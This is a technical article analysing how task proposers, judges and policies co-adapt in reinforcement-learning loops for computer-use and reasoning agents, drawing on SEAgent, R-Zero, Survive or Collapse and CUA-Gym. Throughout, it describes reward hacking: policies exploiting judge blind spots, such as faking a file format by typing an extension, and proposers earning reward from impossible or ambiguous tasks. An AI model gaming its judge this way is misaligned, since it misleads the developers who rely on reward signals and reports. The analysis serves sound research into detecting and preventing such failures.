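# Co-adaptation failures between task proposers, judges and policies in self-evolving agent training

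## The training loop and how its three parts affect one another

Computer-use agents are AI systems that operate software through its graphical interface. They receive the screen as an image and respond with mouse clicks, typing and scrolling, so in principle they can use any program a person can. Most run on a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text and produces text, here the next action. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2026) contrasts them with older automation scripts, which rely on fixed screen coordinates or a web page's internal code and break when either changes.

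Developers can train such an agent on recorded human demonstrations, but recordings cost money, become outdated as interfaces change, and limit the agent to roughly what the demonstrators did. In reinforcement learning, the agent instead attempts a task and receives a reward, and an algorithm adjusts it so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. For computer use, the reward is usually a single number at the end of the task, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Hu and colleagues put the length of a task at 50 to 200 steps, and the agent gets no signal during those steps to show which click was wrong.

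In OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks, handwritten scripts score each attempt by inspecting the state of the computer afterward. *ZeroGUI* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025) points out that environments of this kind come with a test set but no training set, and that writing a large training set with its own checking scripts would cost too much. Screenshots are a poor substitute for scripts because the outcome may be in a saved file or a database that the screen does not show. Several research groups have nonetheless used models both to write the tasks and to check the attempts.

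In the training loop, the proposer writes tasks, the policy (or agent) attempts them, and the judge decides whether each attempt succeeded. The policy is the model in training, and the judge's verdict supplies the reward. Co-adaptation occurs when a change in one part alters what earns reward in the others, so that their errors reinforce one another.

### One cycle of SEAgent

*SEAgent* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides a clear example of this loop. The policy is UI-TARS-7B-DPO, an openly available computer-use model with seven billion parameters. The proposer, called the Curriculum Generator, is the language model Qwen2.5-72B. The judge, called the World State Model, is a small vision-language model that the researchers fine-tuned on 860 recorded attempts in Chrome. GPT-4o labelled those attempts, and the researchers kept only the labels that agreed with OSWorld's own scripts.

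In LibreOffice Impress, a slide editor, a cycle goes like this:

1. The World State Model receives a screenshot of the freshly opened program and writes captions for the buttons and menus.
2. The Curriculum Generator turns the captions into a first batch of simple tasks (about 150 per application on average) and a first "guidebook", a running document on how the software works. One of the tasks is "add a rectangle".
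3. The policy attempts each task.
4. The World State Model goes through the screenshots of the whole attempt. It returns a verdict, picks out redundant steps and the first mistaken one, and describes what changed on the screen. For the rectangle it records a success, and notes that a blue box appeared together with a panel for fill, line, colour, width, transparency and corner style.
5. The Curriculum Generator takes in the verdict and the descriptions, adds the properties of rectangles to the guidebook, and writes harder tasks that use them, such as "draw a green rectangle with 50% transparency".
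6. The training algorithm updates the policy on the judged steps, and the updated policy attempts the new tasks.

The Curriculum Generator has no access to the screen. It receives information about Impress only as text from the World State Model, so the judge also supplies the proposer's descriptions of the software. A wrong description can enter the guidebook and affect tasks for as long as it stays there.

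The policy update also depends on how the judge assesses individual actions. When the World State Model accepts an attempt and finds no redundant steps, every action in it becomes an example of correct behaviour. When it rejects an attempt, the actions before the first mistake still count as correct, and the update trains the policy away from the mistaken action. Wrongly accepting an attempt can therefore train the policy to repeat the mistakes in it.

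### GRPO: comparing attempts within a group

A training algorithm needs to know whether a reward was better than expected. Older methods train a second network to predict the expected reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without it and uses other attempts at the same task as the yardstick. The policy attempts one task *G* times, the judge scores every attempt, and attempt *i*, with reward *r*ᵢ, gets the advantage

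*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The update makes actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and actions in other attempts less likely. A limit restricts how far one update can move the policy.

If the judge accepts two attempts in a group of eight, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If the judge accepts only one attempt, that attempt gets +2.65. GRPO therefore gives the largest weight to rare successes, which is sensible when they are real. But if the policy fails all eight times and the judge accepts one attempt by mistake, that failed attempt gets the same +2.65.

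If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the group. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe this problem for groups of successes in *MobileGUI-RL*, a system for training phone agents. They reward shorter successful attempts more, so that some difference remains. Yang, Su and colleagues, who use groups of 64 desktop attempts, discard the uniform groups.

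Uniform groups are common when tasks are very easy or very hard for the policy. If attempts are independent and the policy passes one time in ten, a group of eight is uniform 43% of the time. At one pass in a hundred, a group of 64 is uniform 53% of the time. This is the main reason to want a proposer that adjusts task difficulty to the policy's ability.

SEAgent applies GRPO to single steps, whereas most of these systems compare whole attempts. For a step that the World State Model has labelled correct, the policy produces eight candidate actions. Each candidate earns reward for matching the labelled action's type and for being close to it, measured by distance for clicks and by character overlap for typed text. The calculation within the group is the same as in the other systems.

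### Counting the judge's errors

Two rates describe a judge that returns yes or no. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attempts that it accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attempts that it accepts. Here is an invented example with 100 attempts:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt succeeded | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Attempt failed | 14 | 56 | 70 |
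| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

The TPR is 24/30, or 80%, and the FPR is 14/70, or 20%. The true success rate is 30%. The judged pass rate, the share of all attempts that the judge accepts, is 38%, which leaves a judge-truth gap of 8 percentage points. In general, with *s* for the true success rate,

judged pass rate = TPR × *s* + FPR × (1 − *s*)

Researchers often report precision instead, the share of accepted attempts that succeeded. Here it is 24/38, or 63%. Precision depends on the agent and the tasks as much as on the judge. If the same judge scores harder tasks, on which the policy succeeds 10% of the time, it accepts 8 successes and 18 failures per hundred attempts. Precision drops to 31% and the gap doubles to 16 points, although the judge has not changed. A proposer that raises difficulty faster than the policy improves lowers precision and widens the gap in the same way.

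A small gap between the judged pass rate and the true success rate doesn't guarantee accurate rewards either. At a true success rate of 50%, this judge accepts 40 successes and 10 failures out of every 100 attempts, so the two rates match even though a fifth of the rewarded attempts are failures.

### How accurate SEAgent's judge was, and what the loop achieved

Sun and colleagues tested the World State Model on attempts at OSWorld's 339 feasible tasks, using the benchmark's scripts as ground truth, and measured a precision of 73.9%. Precision was 69.3% on the subset of professional and office software, the kind that SEAgent then trained on, so about three in ten accepted attempts in that subset were failures. On the full set with the same screenshots, GPT-4o reached 74.6%, and the base model from which the World State Model was fine-tuned reached 20.0%.

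They also report that 90.5% of the attempts the judge rejected on the full set had really failed. Calculating the FPR from these two figures also requires the share of test attempts that succeeded, which they do not give. If it was one in five (a guess, but in the range of the agents they used), the TPR would be about 60% and the FPR about 5%. Although such a judge looks strict, the same rates would give a precision of 37% on tasks where the policy succeeds only 5% of the time, so most of the attempts it accepted would be failures.

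The loop still raised average success on five OSWorld applications (VS Code, GIMP, Impress, the VLC media player and LibreOffice Writer) from 11.3% to 34.5%, as measured by the benchmark's scripts rather than the World State Model's verdicts. To reach 34.5%, the researchers first used the loop to train a separate specialist for each application. The specialists averaged 32.2%. The researchers then trained a fresh model on 3,500 of the specialists' successful attempts and ran the loop again across all five applications. Training one model on all five applications from the start gave 30.6%.

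A judge can evidently still support real learning over a short run when three in ten of its acceptances are wrong. Each specialist trained for only three phases, because the gains levelled off after that. Errors that build up over many rounds would have had little time to show.

The choice of judge made a large difference. Success on VS Code was 13.0% before training and rose to 34.8% after GRPO with the World State Model as judge. With an untuned Qwen2.5-VL-72B as judge, it was 11.6% after GRPO and 10.1% after simple imitation of accepted steps. These last two results are only weak evidence that training made the model worse. The percentages fit 23 tasks run three times, and if that was the setup, 13.0% and 10.1% differ by two successes out of 69. The evidence that training with the untuned judge failed to improve the model is much stronger, since GRPO produced 8 successes with that judge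 and 24 with the World State Model.

Results on the generated tasks are harder to interpret. In the first round for VS Code, the researchers count 112 successes and 39 failures, a pass rate of 74%, from a policy that scored 13% on OSWorld's VS Code tasks. Much of that gap is due to difficulty, since the first generated tasks were deliberately basic. Some of it may be due to the judge accepting failed attempts, but nobody reports an independent check of the generated tasks, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

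These figures are now out of date. When Sun and colleagues applied the same pipeline to a newer base model, UI-TARS-1.5, it started far higher and gained less, for example rising from 51.5% to 56.9% on GIMP. They suspect that the model's training data already covered OSWorld. The gains were larger on scientific programs that were new to the model, such as the algebra program KAlgebra, where it rose from 11.6% to 21.3%. Work in 2026 has moved towards the wider web. *WebGym* (2026) reports a rise from 26.2% to 42.9% on its own test tasks for an eight-billion-parameter visual agent, and *OpenWebRL* (2026) trains a small model with group-relative updates in live browsers. Each group tests on different tasks, so the systems cannot be ranked by these results.

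### Which parts learn, and which only receive new input

Three other systems build the loop in different ways. In *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained web-browsing agents on tasks that a prompted model wrote from little more than a website's name. In ZeroGUI, GPT-4o wrote more than 4,000 desktop tasks before training began, and a prompted model judged the attempts by repeated voting. According to *DynaWeb* (2026), Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a web agent in *WebRL* whose curriculum comes from its own failures, with a trained reward model as judge.

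| System | Policy | Proposer | Judge | Do verdicts affect which tasks come next? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAgent | Trained, with GRPO on single steps and a penalty for mistakes | Prompted, weights frozen, guidebook rewritten each phase | Fine-tuned beforehand, then frozen | Yes, through the next prompt |
| PAE | Trained, by imitating accepted attempts | Prompted, frozen | Prompted, frozen | No |
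| ZeroGUI | Trained, with GRPO on whole attempts | Prompted before training, then idle | Prompted, frozen | Only by dropping tasks with uniform verdicts |
| WebRL | Trained, with an actor-critic method | Prompted to rewrite failed tasks | Trained reward model | Yes, through the choice of tasks to rewrite |

Zhou and colleagues justify this kind of loop by arguing that a model may find it easier to judge a task than to complete it. For example, it may easily confirm that a product is in the shopping cart but struggle to put it there. Their best evidence is a run in which Qwen2-VL-7B acted as both proposer and judge. Although it could complete only 7.5% of the tasks on a set of self-hosted websites, the run raised the policy's success rate from 18.0% to 23.1%, according to scripts that checked the outcome. SEAgent, however, failed with a much larger untuned judge. The difference is probably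 due to what the judge has to read. PAE's judge looked at the last three screenshots and the agent's answer. On OSWorld, Qwen2.5-VL-72B judged with 41.5% precision from the last screenshot and 26.8% from the full sequence.

PAE's judge disagreed with human annotators on 8.6% of attempts. The same model, Claude 3 Sonnet, judged both training and the evaluation on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites, where the pass rate rose from 14.9% to 22.3%. The improvement was probably real, because pass rates measured by scripts on the self-hosted sites rose by a similar amount, from 18.0% to 24.6%. When Zhou and colleagues switched to a judge that scored each step, it was too generous and the policy ended up worse than before training.

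All four proposers run on prompts. SEAgent's proposer adapts even though its weights are frozen, because each round it gets a new prompt and so produces a new task distribution. It generates the next batch of tasks from the current guidebook, the current tasks, the verdicts and the screen descriptions, and the judge writes much of this input. The prompt instructs the model to increase the difficulty and to reinforce whatever the agent struggled with.

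Suppose the policy draws the green rectangle, opens the transparency panel, and leaves the value at zero, but the judge accepts the attempt. The record now lists the task as a success, so the Curriculum Generator moves on to something that presupposes transparency, perhaps two overlapping shapes. The policy lacks the skill, so its true success rate falls on the new batch. By the arithmetic above, a larger share of the judge's acceptances will then be false. If the judge instead rejects a good attempt, the Curriculum Generator keeps proposing tasks that practice a skill the policy already has. These examples illustrate what the design allows; Sun and colleagues did not trace such a chain.

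In WebRL, the judge's verdicts also affect which tasks are proposed next. According to *AutoGLM* (2024), which builds on WebRL, the system takes instructions that the agent failed, rewrites them to be simpler or more complicated, filters the results with its critic (the network that estimates expected reward), and uses them in the next phase. If the judge wrongly accepted a failed attempt, the proposer would not rework that task. Verdicts cannot change what the proposer writes in PAE or ZeroGUI, though in ZeroGUI they can remove a task from training.

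### Reward hacking and co-adaptation

Reward hacking occurs when a learner finds ways to score well without doing what the designers wanted. In its ordinary form, a single policy learns from a fixed judge and a fixed supply of tasks. The policy finds a blind spot, a kind of failed attempt that the judge reliably accepts, and training makes that behaviour more frequent. The judged pass rate rises while the true success rate stalls. This can happen in PAE or ZeroGUI. Because the judge is fixed, the blind spot doesn't change, so an auditor who finds it can count how often the policy uses it.

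The judge's false verdicts influence the proposer as well as the policy, so the proposer may write more tasks of the kind the judge gets wrong. If developers retrain the judge on the policy's recent attempts, the judge's own errors can become its training labels.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey published in August 2026, list the ways in which training on self-generated experience fails:

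- Difficulty miscalibration. The proposer drifts towards trivial or impossible tasks, rewards within a group become nearly constant, and GRPO's advantages vanish.
- Co-adaptive reward hacking. The policy exploits the judge's blind spots while tasks and verdicts come from the same loop. Proposer and judge may settle on conventions that fit each other and are wrong by any outside standard.
- Distributional narrowing. New tasks cluster around what the policy already does well.
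- Non-stationarity. The environment or opponent shifts as the policy learns, which makes updates noisier and the credit for a long attempt harder to assign.
- Environment fidelity and cost. Models that simulate or assess the environment pass their errors on to every attempt, and checking those models brings back much of the human work that the loop was supposed to save.

Only the second entry is co-adaptation by definition. Miscalibration and narrowing can both occur with a perfect judge, though a bad judge can cause or hide either one. The survey's examples for the first four entries come mostly from mathematics, code, tool use and games. It discusses ZeroGUI and SEAgent under environment fidelity and argues that their judges inherit the errors of the underlying models, but it adds no new measurements of computer-use agents.

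Freezing a component is one way to distinguish ordinary reward hacking from co-adaptation, and Yang, Fu and colleagues include this kind of test among their checks on the health of a closed loop. For SEAgent, one could fix the task list after the first phase, train as before, and compare independently checked verdicts from this run and the full loop on a common set of tasks. If the judge-truth gap grew equally fast in both runs, ordinary reward hacking would be enough to explain it. Faster growth with the live proposer would point to co-adaptation. Sun and colleagues swapped judges and compared methods of writing tasks, but they did not run this comparison. Their work therefore establishes that the feedback path exists in a working computer-use system, but not how much harm it does.

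## How misjudged tasks enter training, and how filters keep them out

Researchers working on mathematics, code and general text have trained the proposer by reinforcement learning instead of only prompting it, so the proposer needs its own reward. This usually rewards tasks that the policy sometimes passes and sometimes fails, because a group of identical verdicts gives GRPO no learning signal. In a closed loop, though, the pass rate can only come from the judge's verdicts.

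### What a proposer earns from a bad task

For a single task with true success rate *s*, the judged pass rate *p* adds the successes that the judge recognises to the failures that it accepts:

*p* = *s* × TPR + (1 − *s*) × FPR

Suppose the proposer earns *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of a yes-or-no reward, where *p* is the fraction of attempts the judge accepts. This is zero when every attempt gets the same verdict and peaks at 0.25 when the judge accepts half of them.

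If the policy succeeds 10% of the time on a sound but hard task, and the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05, the judge accepts a fraction *p* = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135 of attempts, and the proposer earns about 0.12. Even on this task, a third of the accepted attempts are failures (0.045 out of 0.135).

Suppose the proposer sets an impossible task, asking the agent to save a presentation in a file format that Impress cannot write. In half of its attempts, the policy saves the file in the ordinary format and types the requested extension into the file name. The judge accepts these attempts because the file name on the screen looks right. Here *s* is 0 and the FPR is 0.5, so *p* is 0.5 and the proposer receives a reward of 0.25, the maximum for any task. With a perfect judge, the reward would be 0 for the impossible task and 0.09 for the hard one.

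The policy also trains on these verdicts. Typing the extension is the only behaviour rewarded on this task, so it becomes more common, until perhaps 90% of attempts end that way. The FPR is then 0.9, even though the judge has not changed, because the FPR also depends on how the policy fails. The proposer's reward drops to 0.09, less than it gets for the sound task, so it switches to proposing other tasks.

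However, the policy keeps the habit. If the habit spreads to the sound task and raises the judge's FPR there from 0.05 to 0.30, *p* becomes 0.36 and three-quarters of the accepted attempts are failures. The proposer's reward for that task roughly doubles, from 0.12 to 0.23, only because the judge is wrong more often. These numbers are invented, but the formula implies the same direction of change whenever *p* starts below one half.

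Some systems instead give the proposer a reward of 1 − *p*, which increases as the policy fails more often. The table compares the two rewards.

| Task | *s* | TPR | FPR | *p* | *p*(1 − *p*) | 1 − *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound but hard | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.135 | 0.117 | 0.865 |
| Impossible, judge fooled half the time | 0 | n/a | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Impossible, blind spot fully exploited | 0 | n/a | 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.100 |
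| Impossible, judge rarely fooled | 0 | n/a | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.950 |
| Easy, but judge misses most successes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.086 | 0.905 |

Under 1 − *p*, a blind spot that the policy can exploit lowers the proposer's reward. The highest rewards go to impossible tasks on which the judge is strict, followed by easy tasks whose successes the judge fails to recognise. Much of the damage is wasted effort, since the judge rejects every attempt in most groups. But at an FPR of 0.05, about a third of groups of eight attempts at an impossible task contain at least one acceptance, and each of those groups trains the policy on a failure.

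Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) use this reward in *J-Zero*, which trains a proposer, a policy and a judge on text tasks. The proposer earns 1 minus the judge's average score, less a penalty for repetitive tasks. *J-Zero* then generates a larger pool of tasks and keeps those on which the judge's scores vary most, which should remove hopeless tasks. But this filter brings back the weakness of *p*(1 − *p*), since scores can vary either because the answers differ in quality or because the judge is inconsistent.

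### Why a difficulty filter does not catch them

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) use a reward with the same peak in *R-Zero*, a system that trains a proposer and a policy on mathematics questions. The reward is 1 − 2|*p* − ½|, which is 1 when the pass rate *p* is one half and falls linearly to 0 on either side. They justify it with an earlier result that the distance (KL divergence) between the current policy and the best one is at least *p*(1 − *p*)/2β², where β is a constant of the training method. This lower bound is highest when *p* is one half, so tasks near a 50% pass rate have the most guaranteed room for improvement.

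But "best" in that result means best according to the reward in use. When the reward comes from a fallible judge, the room for improvement includes getting better at fooling the judge.

Huang and colleagues also filter the questions before training on them. The policy answers each question ten times, and they keep it only if three to seven answers match the most common one. Suppose someone filtered desktop tasks the same way, keeping those where the judge passed three to seven of ten attempts. The sound but hard task above would get through 14% of the time and the impossible one 89% of the time. The rate for the impossible task would fall to 7% only after the policy had learned to exploit the blind spot fully.

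ZeroGUI's rule of dropping uniform groups is weaker still. It removes every impossible task if the judge is perfect. But if the judge has an independent 5% chance of accepting each failed attempt, an impossible task survives a group of 64 attempts 96% of the time. Neither calculation comes from measurements of a computer-use system, but both show that a filter based only on judged pass rates measures difficulty and judge error together.

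### How R-Zero's labels got worse

R-Zero has no separate judge. The policy's most common answer to a question becomes the label, and during training an answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if not. In each iteration, Huang and colleagues train the proposer, generate 8,000 candidate questions, filter and label them, and train the policy for 15 steps.

A check of 200 questions from each of the first three iterations, which treated GPT-4o's answers as correct, found that the share of correct labels fell from 79% to 69% and then to 63%. A separate check with Gemini as the reference gave lower figures and a steeper fall. Most of this analysis used Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model that averaged 42.6 across the mathematics benchmarks before training.

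| Policy training step | Labels correct (GPT-4o as reference) | Labels correct (Gemini as reference) | Labels correct when one model writes and answers | R-Zero's mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 79.0% | 71.0% | 63.4% | 48.1 |
| 30 | 69.0% | 56.2% | 46.6% | 48.4 |
| 45 | 63.0% | 48.8% | 32.6% | 49.1 |
| 60 | not given | 42.2% | 33.8% | 46.5 |

Huang and colleagues attribute the fall in label accuracy to the majority vote becoming less reliable as the questions got harder. This is supported by results from the policy saved at step 15, which agreed with GPT-4o on 59% of the first set of questions, 53% of the second and 47% of the third. But the questions may instead have got worse. GPT-4o's answer to an ambiguous question is arbitrary too, so agreement with it would also fall. Estimates of label accuracy from the two reference models differ by 8 to 14 points at the same step,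 so the exact level is uncertain, but both estimates fall by far more than sampling error would explain.

Benchmark scores kept rising for three iterations while the labels got worse. The scores peaked at step 45, when somewhere between 49% and 63% of labels were correct, and then dropped.

Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main cause of the eventual drop, and suspect a loss of diversity from training on self-generated data. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked at step 15, when about 71% of its labels were correct, whereas the four-billion model kept improving as its label accuracy fell to 49%. This comparison exaggerates the difference between the models, because the small model lost only a quarter of a point in the next iteration. Its first real drop, of about two points, came at step 45, with 51% of labels correct, and the four-billion model's came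 at 42%. Larger models seem to tolerate more wrong labels, but the difference is about nine percentage points of label accuracy rather than 22.

When one model filled both roles, the labels were less accurate at every step than with separate models, and the mathematics score peaked at 47.3 in the first iteration before falling to 43.9. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. A computer-use loop in which one model proposes and judges tasks has a similar arrangement, but these figures are not estimates of how it would perform.

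Vision-language models show the same decline. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that VisPlay's estimated label accuracy falls from 72% in the first round to 61% in the third, as its question writer gets stronger. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), by contrast, the accuracy of self-made labels rises from one iteration to the next. That method draws its questions from an existing unlabelled pool, so no proposer is pushing towards questions the policy can't settle. The two designs also differ in other ways, but one would expect this contrast if the proposer causes much of the decline.

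### The same rewards with and without a gate

The obvious remedy is a task gate, which checks tasks before the model trains on them. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) is the most controlled experiment on how much such a gate achieves. It started from Qwen3-4B-Base and followed the design of *Absolute Zero* (2025), in which one model writes coding tasks and solves them, using a different prompt for each role.

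The proposer writes a Python function and an input. The policy has to predict what the program prints. A program executor can run the code and find the true answer, and the researchers varied whether each role's reward used it:

- The policy's reward is either "grounded" or "intrinsic". A grounded reward is 1 for matching the executor's output and 0 otherwise. An intrinsic reward is the share of the 16 answers in the group that agree with this one, so an answer that 12 of the 16 attempts give earns 0.75 whether or not it is right.
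- The proposer earns 1 minus the policy's pass rate over eight fresh attempts. The grounded version measures the pass rate against the executor's output, and the intrinsic version against the output that the proposer itself claimed.
- With the gate on, a task enters the training pool only if its program runs and gives the same output twice. With the gate off, anything that the software can parse as a task gets in.

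They repeated the experiment on a small artificial language with 15 operators and two integer variables. Every valid expression has exactly one integer answer, and the model cannot have seen the language before. The gate here requires an expression to return a value at all 25 points of a test grid, which excludes errors such as division by zero.

They ran seven of the eight possible combinations, leaving out the gated run with an intrinsic proposer and a grounded policy. The figures show accuracy on held-out tasks.

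| Proposer's reward | Policy's reward | Gate | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Intrinsic | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
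| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On Python, runs with the gate reached an accuracy of 0.67 to 0.71, even when no reward used the true answer. Accuracy in runs without the gate fell below 0.01, far worse than before training, even when both rewards used the executor. The gated runs also improved at predicting inputs and writing code, while the ungated runs collapsed on both.

Ungated runs with an intrinsic reward failed because the policy could earn more most easily by making all 16 answers agree. Agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks, so the worst data earned the highest reward. Once all the answers agree, each earns a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero and training no longer changes the policy. Pu and colleagues measure this failure as the gap between the policy's reward and its true accuracy. Without the gate, the gap reached about 1.0, the largest possible value,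 within roughly 200 steps. With the gate, it stayed much smaller.

A grounded reward gives no credit for agreement alone. The proposer instead filled the pool with programs whose output depends on details such as random hash order, decimal formatting or side effects. The executor could have given any of several answers to such a program, so matching its answer is partly luck.

Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward they tested is sufficient without the gate. That is true of Python but too strong for the small language, where both ungated runs with a grounded policy stayed near the starting accuracy of 0.53. They acknowledge this in the body of the paper, explaining that the small language serves the same purpose as the gate because it makes ambiguous answers impossible. Their test in that language used 150 expressions per run, which gives a standard error of about four points. The drops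 to 0.38 and 0.18 are therefore clear, but the gains to around 0.60 and the difference between 0.58 without the gate and 0.60 with it are too small to be clear.

### A proposer that knows the truth can speed up the collapse

Without the gate, and with an intrinsic policy that receives no information about the truth, the run with a grounded proposer collapsed in fewer steps than the run with an intrinsic one. Pu and colleagues call this counter-intuitive result the Grounded Proposer Paradox. Their explanation is that a proposer with access to the executor writes clean, well-structured programs, and a policy rewarded for agreement reaches agreement faster on them.

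The proposer's own reward formula is also a problem, because once the policy is wrong about every task, the grounded proposer gets the full reward of 1 whatever it proposes. GRPO then has no differences in reward to steer it toward other tasks.

This finding is weaker than the main one because it compares the speed of two runs that both ended near zero, and the paper mentions no repeated runs. On the small language, the final scores suggest the opposite, with 0.38 for the grounded proposer and 0.18 for the intrinsic one. Even so, the finding suggests that in a computer-use loop, giving the proposer better information about which tasks are feasible may not help if the policy's reward still comes from an unreliable judge.

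### What happens when the gate leaks

Any realistic gate will let some bad tasks through. Pu and colleagues simulated this with a leak rate, ε, the probability that the gate admits a task that fails the execution check. They trained the fully intrinsic version on Python at seven leak rates between 0 and 1.

The problem showed up in the training tasks at a much lower leak rate than in held-out accuracy. At a leak rate of 5%, the gap between reward and true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while held-out accuracy barely moved (0.674 to 0.668). Held-out accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 20%, but fell to 0.004 at 40%.

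The collapse took longer to show in a broader validation average. At a 40% leak rate, that average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, although accuracy on the training task had already fallen to zero. The average fell below its starting value only at a 70% leak rate. By contrast, the theory the researchers cite predicts that with a fixed set of tasks, learning survives until the checker accepts bad items more often than good ones, which would mean no collapse at any leak rate below 100%.

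The share of bad tasks in the pool depends on both the gate's leak rate, which is the fraction of bad tasks it lets through, and the fraction of the proposer's tasks that are bad. If half of the proposals are bad, a leak rate of 5% gives a pool with just under 5% bad tasks, and a leak rate of 40% gives one with 29%. If the proposer drifts until 90% of its proposals are bad, a 5% leak rate gives a pool with 31% bad tasks. A gate can therefore become less effective during training while its error rate stays the same, for the same reason that a judge's precision drops when the tasks get harder.

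To test whether the damage came only from noise early in training, the researchers also tried a strict gate for 150 steps followed by a 5% leak. By step 450 this run had fallen to 0.420, against 0.674 for the run that kept the strict gate throughout. At step 500 the figures were 0.481 and 0.686. They conclude that relaxing the gate does not help even after the model has stabilised.

That is hard to reconcile with the main sweep, where a 5% leak from the first step lowered performance by less than one point. It seems more likely that runs vary a good deal than that a late leak is worse than an early one. If so, the exact thresholds of 5% and 40% deserve little trust. The large difference between a strict gate and no gate is much more reliable.

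Even with a strict gate, the system eventually stopped improving. Late in training, only about 0.7% of proposals entered the pool, which is about one new task per step at the paper's batch size of eight prompts with 16 proposals each. Accuracy in the fully grounded run rose quickly until step 160, then more slowly until step 440 as the policy reused old tasks, and then stopped rising.

Pu and colleagues attribute the low admission rate to the requirement that a task suit the policy's current ability, rather than to an overly strict gate. The share of proposals admitted stayed flat for leak rates up to 20%, and rose only in runs that had already collapsed. They suggest a better curriculum and occasional tasks from outside the loop. On a desktop, estimating the difficulty of one proposal would take eight attempts of perhaps 50 to 200 steps each, and 99 proposals in 100 would be rejected.

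### Does the result carry over to a desktop?

The gate in *Survive or Collapse* takes little compute and is almost perfect because any program that runs has an output. Running the program twice shows whether the output is stable and also supplies the correct answer. Desktop tasks have no equivalent check, because a computer can't execute "make the chart easier to read" and return the right final state. There is also no general test that a menu item exists, that a file contains the data a task refers to, or that an instruction has only one reasonable meaning.

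The natural substitute is to ask another model whether a task looks feasible and clear, but that model will also let some bad tasks through. The simulated gate used by Pu and colleagues admitted bad tasks at random, so the proposer could not learn which kinds would pass. A model's mistakes, however, have patterns. If it tends to accept tasks that mention plausible but missing features, and those tasks earn high rewards, a trained proposer will write more of them and the effective leak rate will rise. The sweep may therefore understate the risk for a learned gate, though this is an inference because the experiment did not include one.

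Even a perfect gate guarantees only that tasks are sound, not that attempts at them are judged correctly. In the example at the start of this section, a third of the accepted attempts at the hard task were failures, and no filter on tasks would have removed them. *Survive or Collapse* tested two rewards for the policy, the true answer and agreement within the group. The claim that gating matters more than the reward is well supported for those two, but untested for a judge with blind spots, such as a vision-language model that reliably accepts a misleading screenshot.

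Finally, all the runs used a single small model, so they can't show whether a frontier-scale policy would collapse later or at a higher leak rate. It might, since R-Zero's larger models resisted collapse for longer than its smaller ones.

### CUA-Gym: one agent builds the task, another writes the check

The nearest computer-use equivalent replaces the executor with a purpose-built checking script for each task. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a pipeline for producing such scripts in *CUA-GYM*. Their concern is that a single AI agent that both sets up a task and writes its check tends to verify its own construction steps instead of whether someone has done the task. They therefore divide the work:

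1. An agent called the Generator reads the task and writes two scripts. One puts a virtual machine into the starting state, and the other puts a second machine into the "golden" state, as it should look when the task is complete.
2. A separate agent, the Discriminator, writes the reward script, which breaks the task into smaller criteria and returns a score between 0 and 1. It can read the task and inspect the state of both machines through a restricted interface, but it cannot open the Generator's scripts or working files.
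3. An Orchestrator applies five conditions. Both of the Generator's scripts must run without error. The reward script must return exactly 1 on the golden state and exactly 0 on the starting state. It must also contain none of a list of shortcuts, such as returning a fixed success value or giving points merely because a file exists.
4. If any condition fails, the agents revise their work, for up to five rounds. After that the pipeline rejects the task.

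These conditions test the reward script at only two points. In the earlier task of drawing a green rectangle with 50% transparency, a script that checks for a green rectangle but ignores the transparency would meet both conditions, giving 0 to the blank slide and 1 to the finished one. It would also accept every attempt that drew the rectangle but left out the transparency.

Two further filters are meant to catch these problems. First, a panel of models from different families reviews each task and its scripts, and a strict majority must approve. Then a strong agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempts the task several times. The reward script and a vision-language judge that looks at the final screenshot both score each attempt. If the two scores disagree too much, the task goes back for repair. If both are always zero, the researchers remove the task as probably unsolvable. They also remove some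 of the tasks that look trivial.

The panel rejected about 3,100 tasks and the trial attempts eliminated another 1,278, which left 32,112. So roughly one in eight tasks that met all five conditions failed a later check. The script and the screenshot judge can each catch some errors that the other misses, since the script can read a saved file and the judge can detect a missing axis label that the script's author did not think of.

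Trial attempts cannot distinguish an impossible task from one that is merely too hard for the teacher. If the teacher succeeds one time in ten and gets four tries (a number assumed for this example), it fails all four 66% of the time, and the filter discards a good task. Such a filter also tends to limit the curriculum to what an existing agent can already do.

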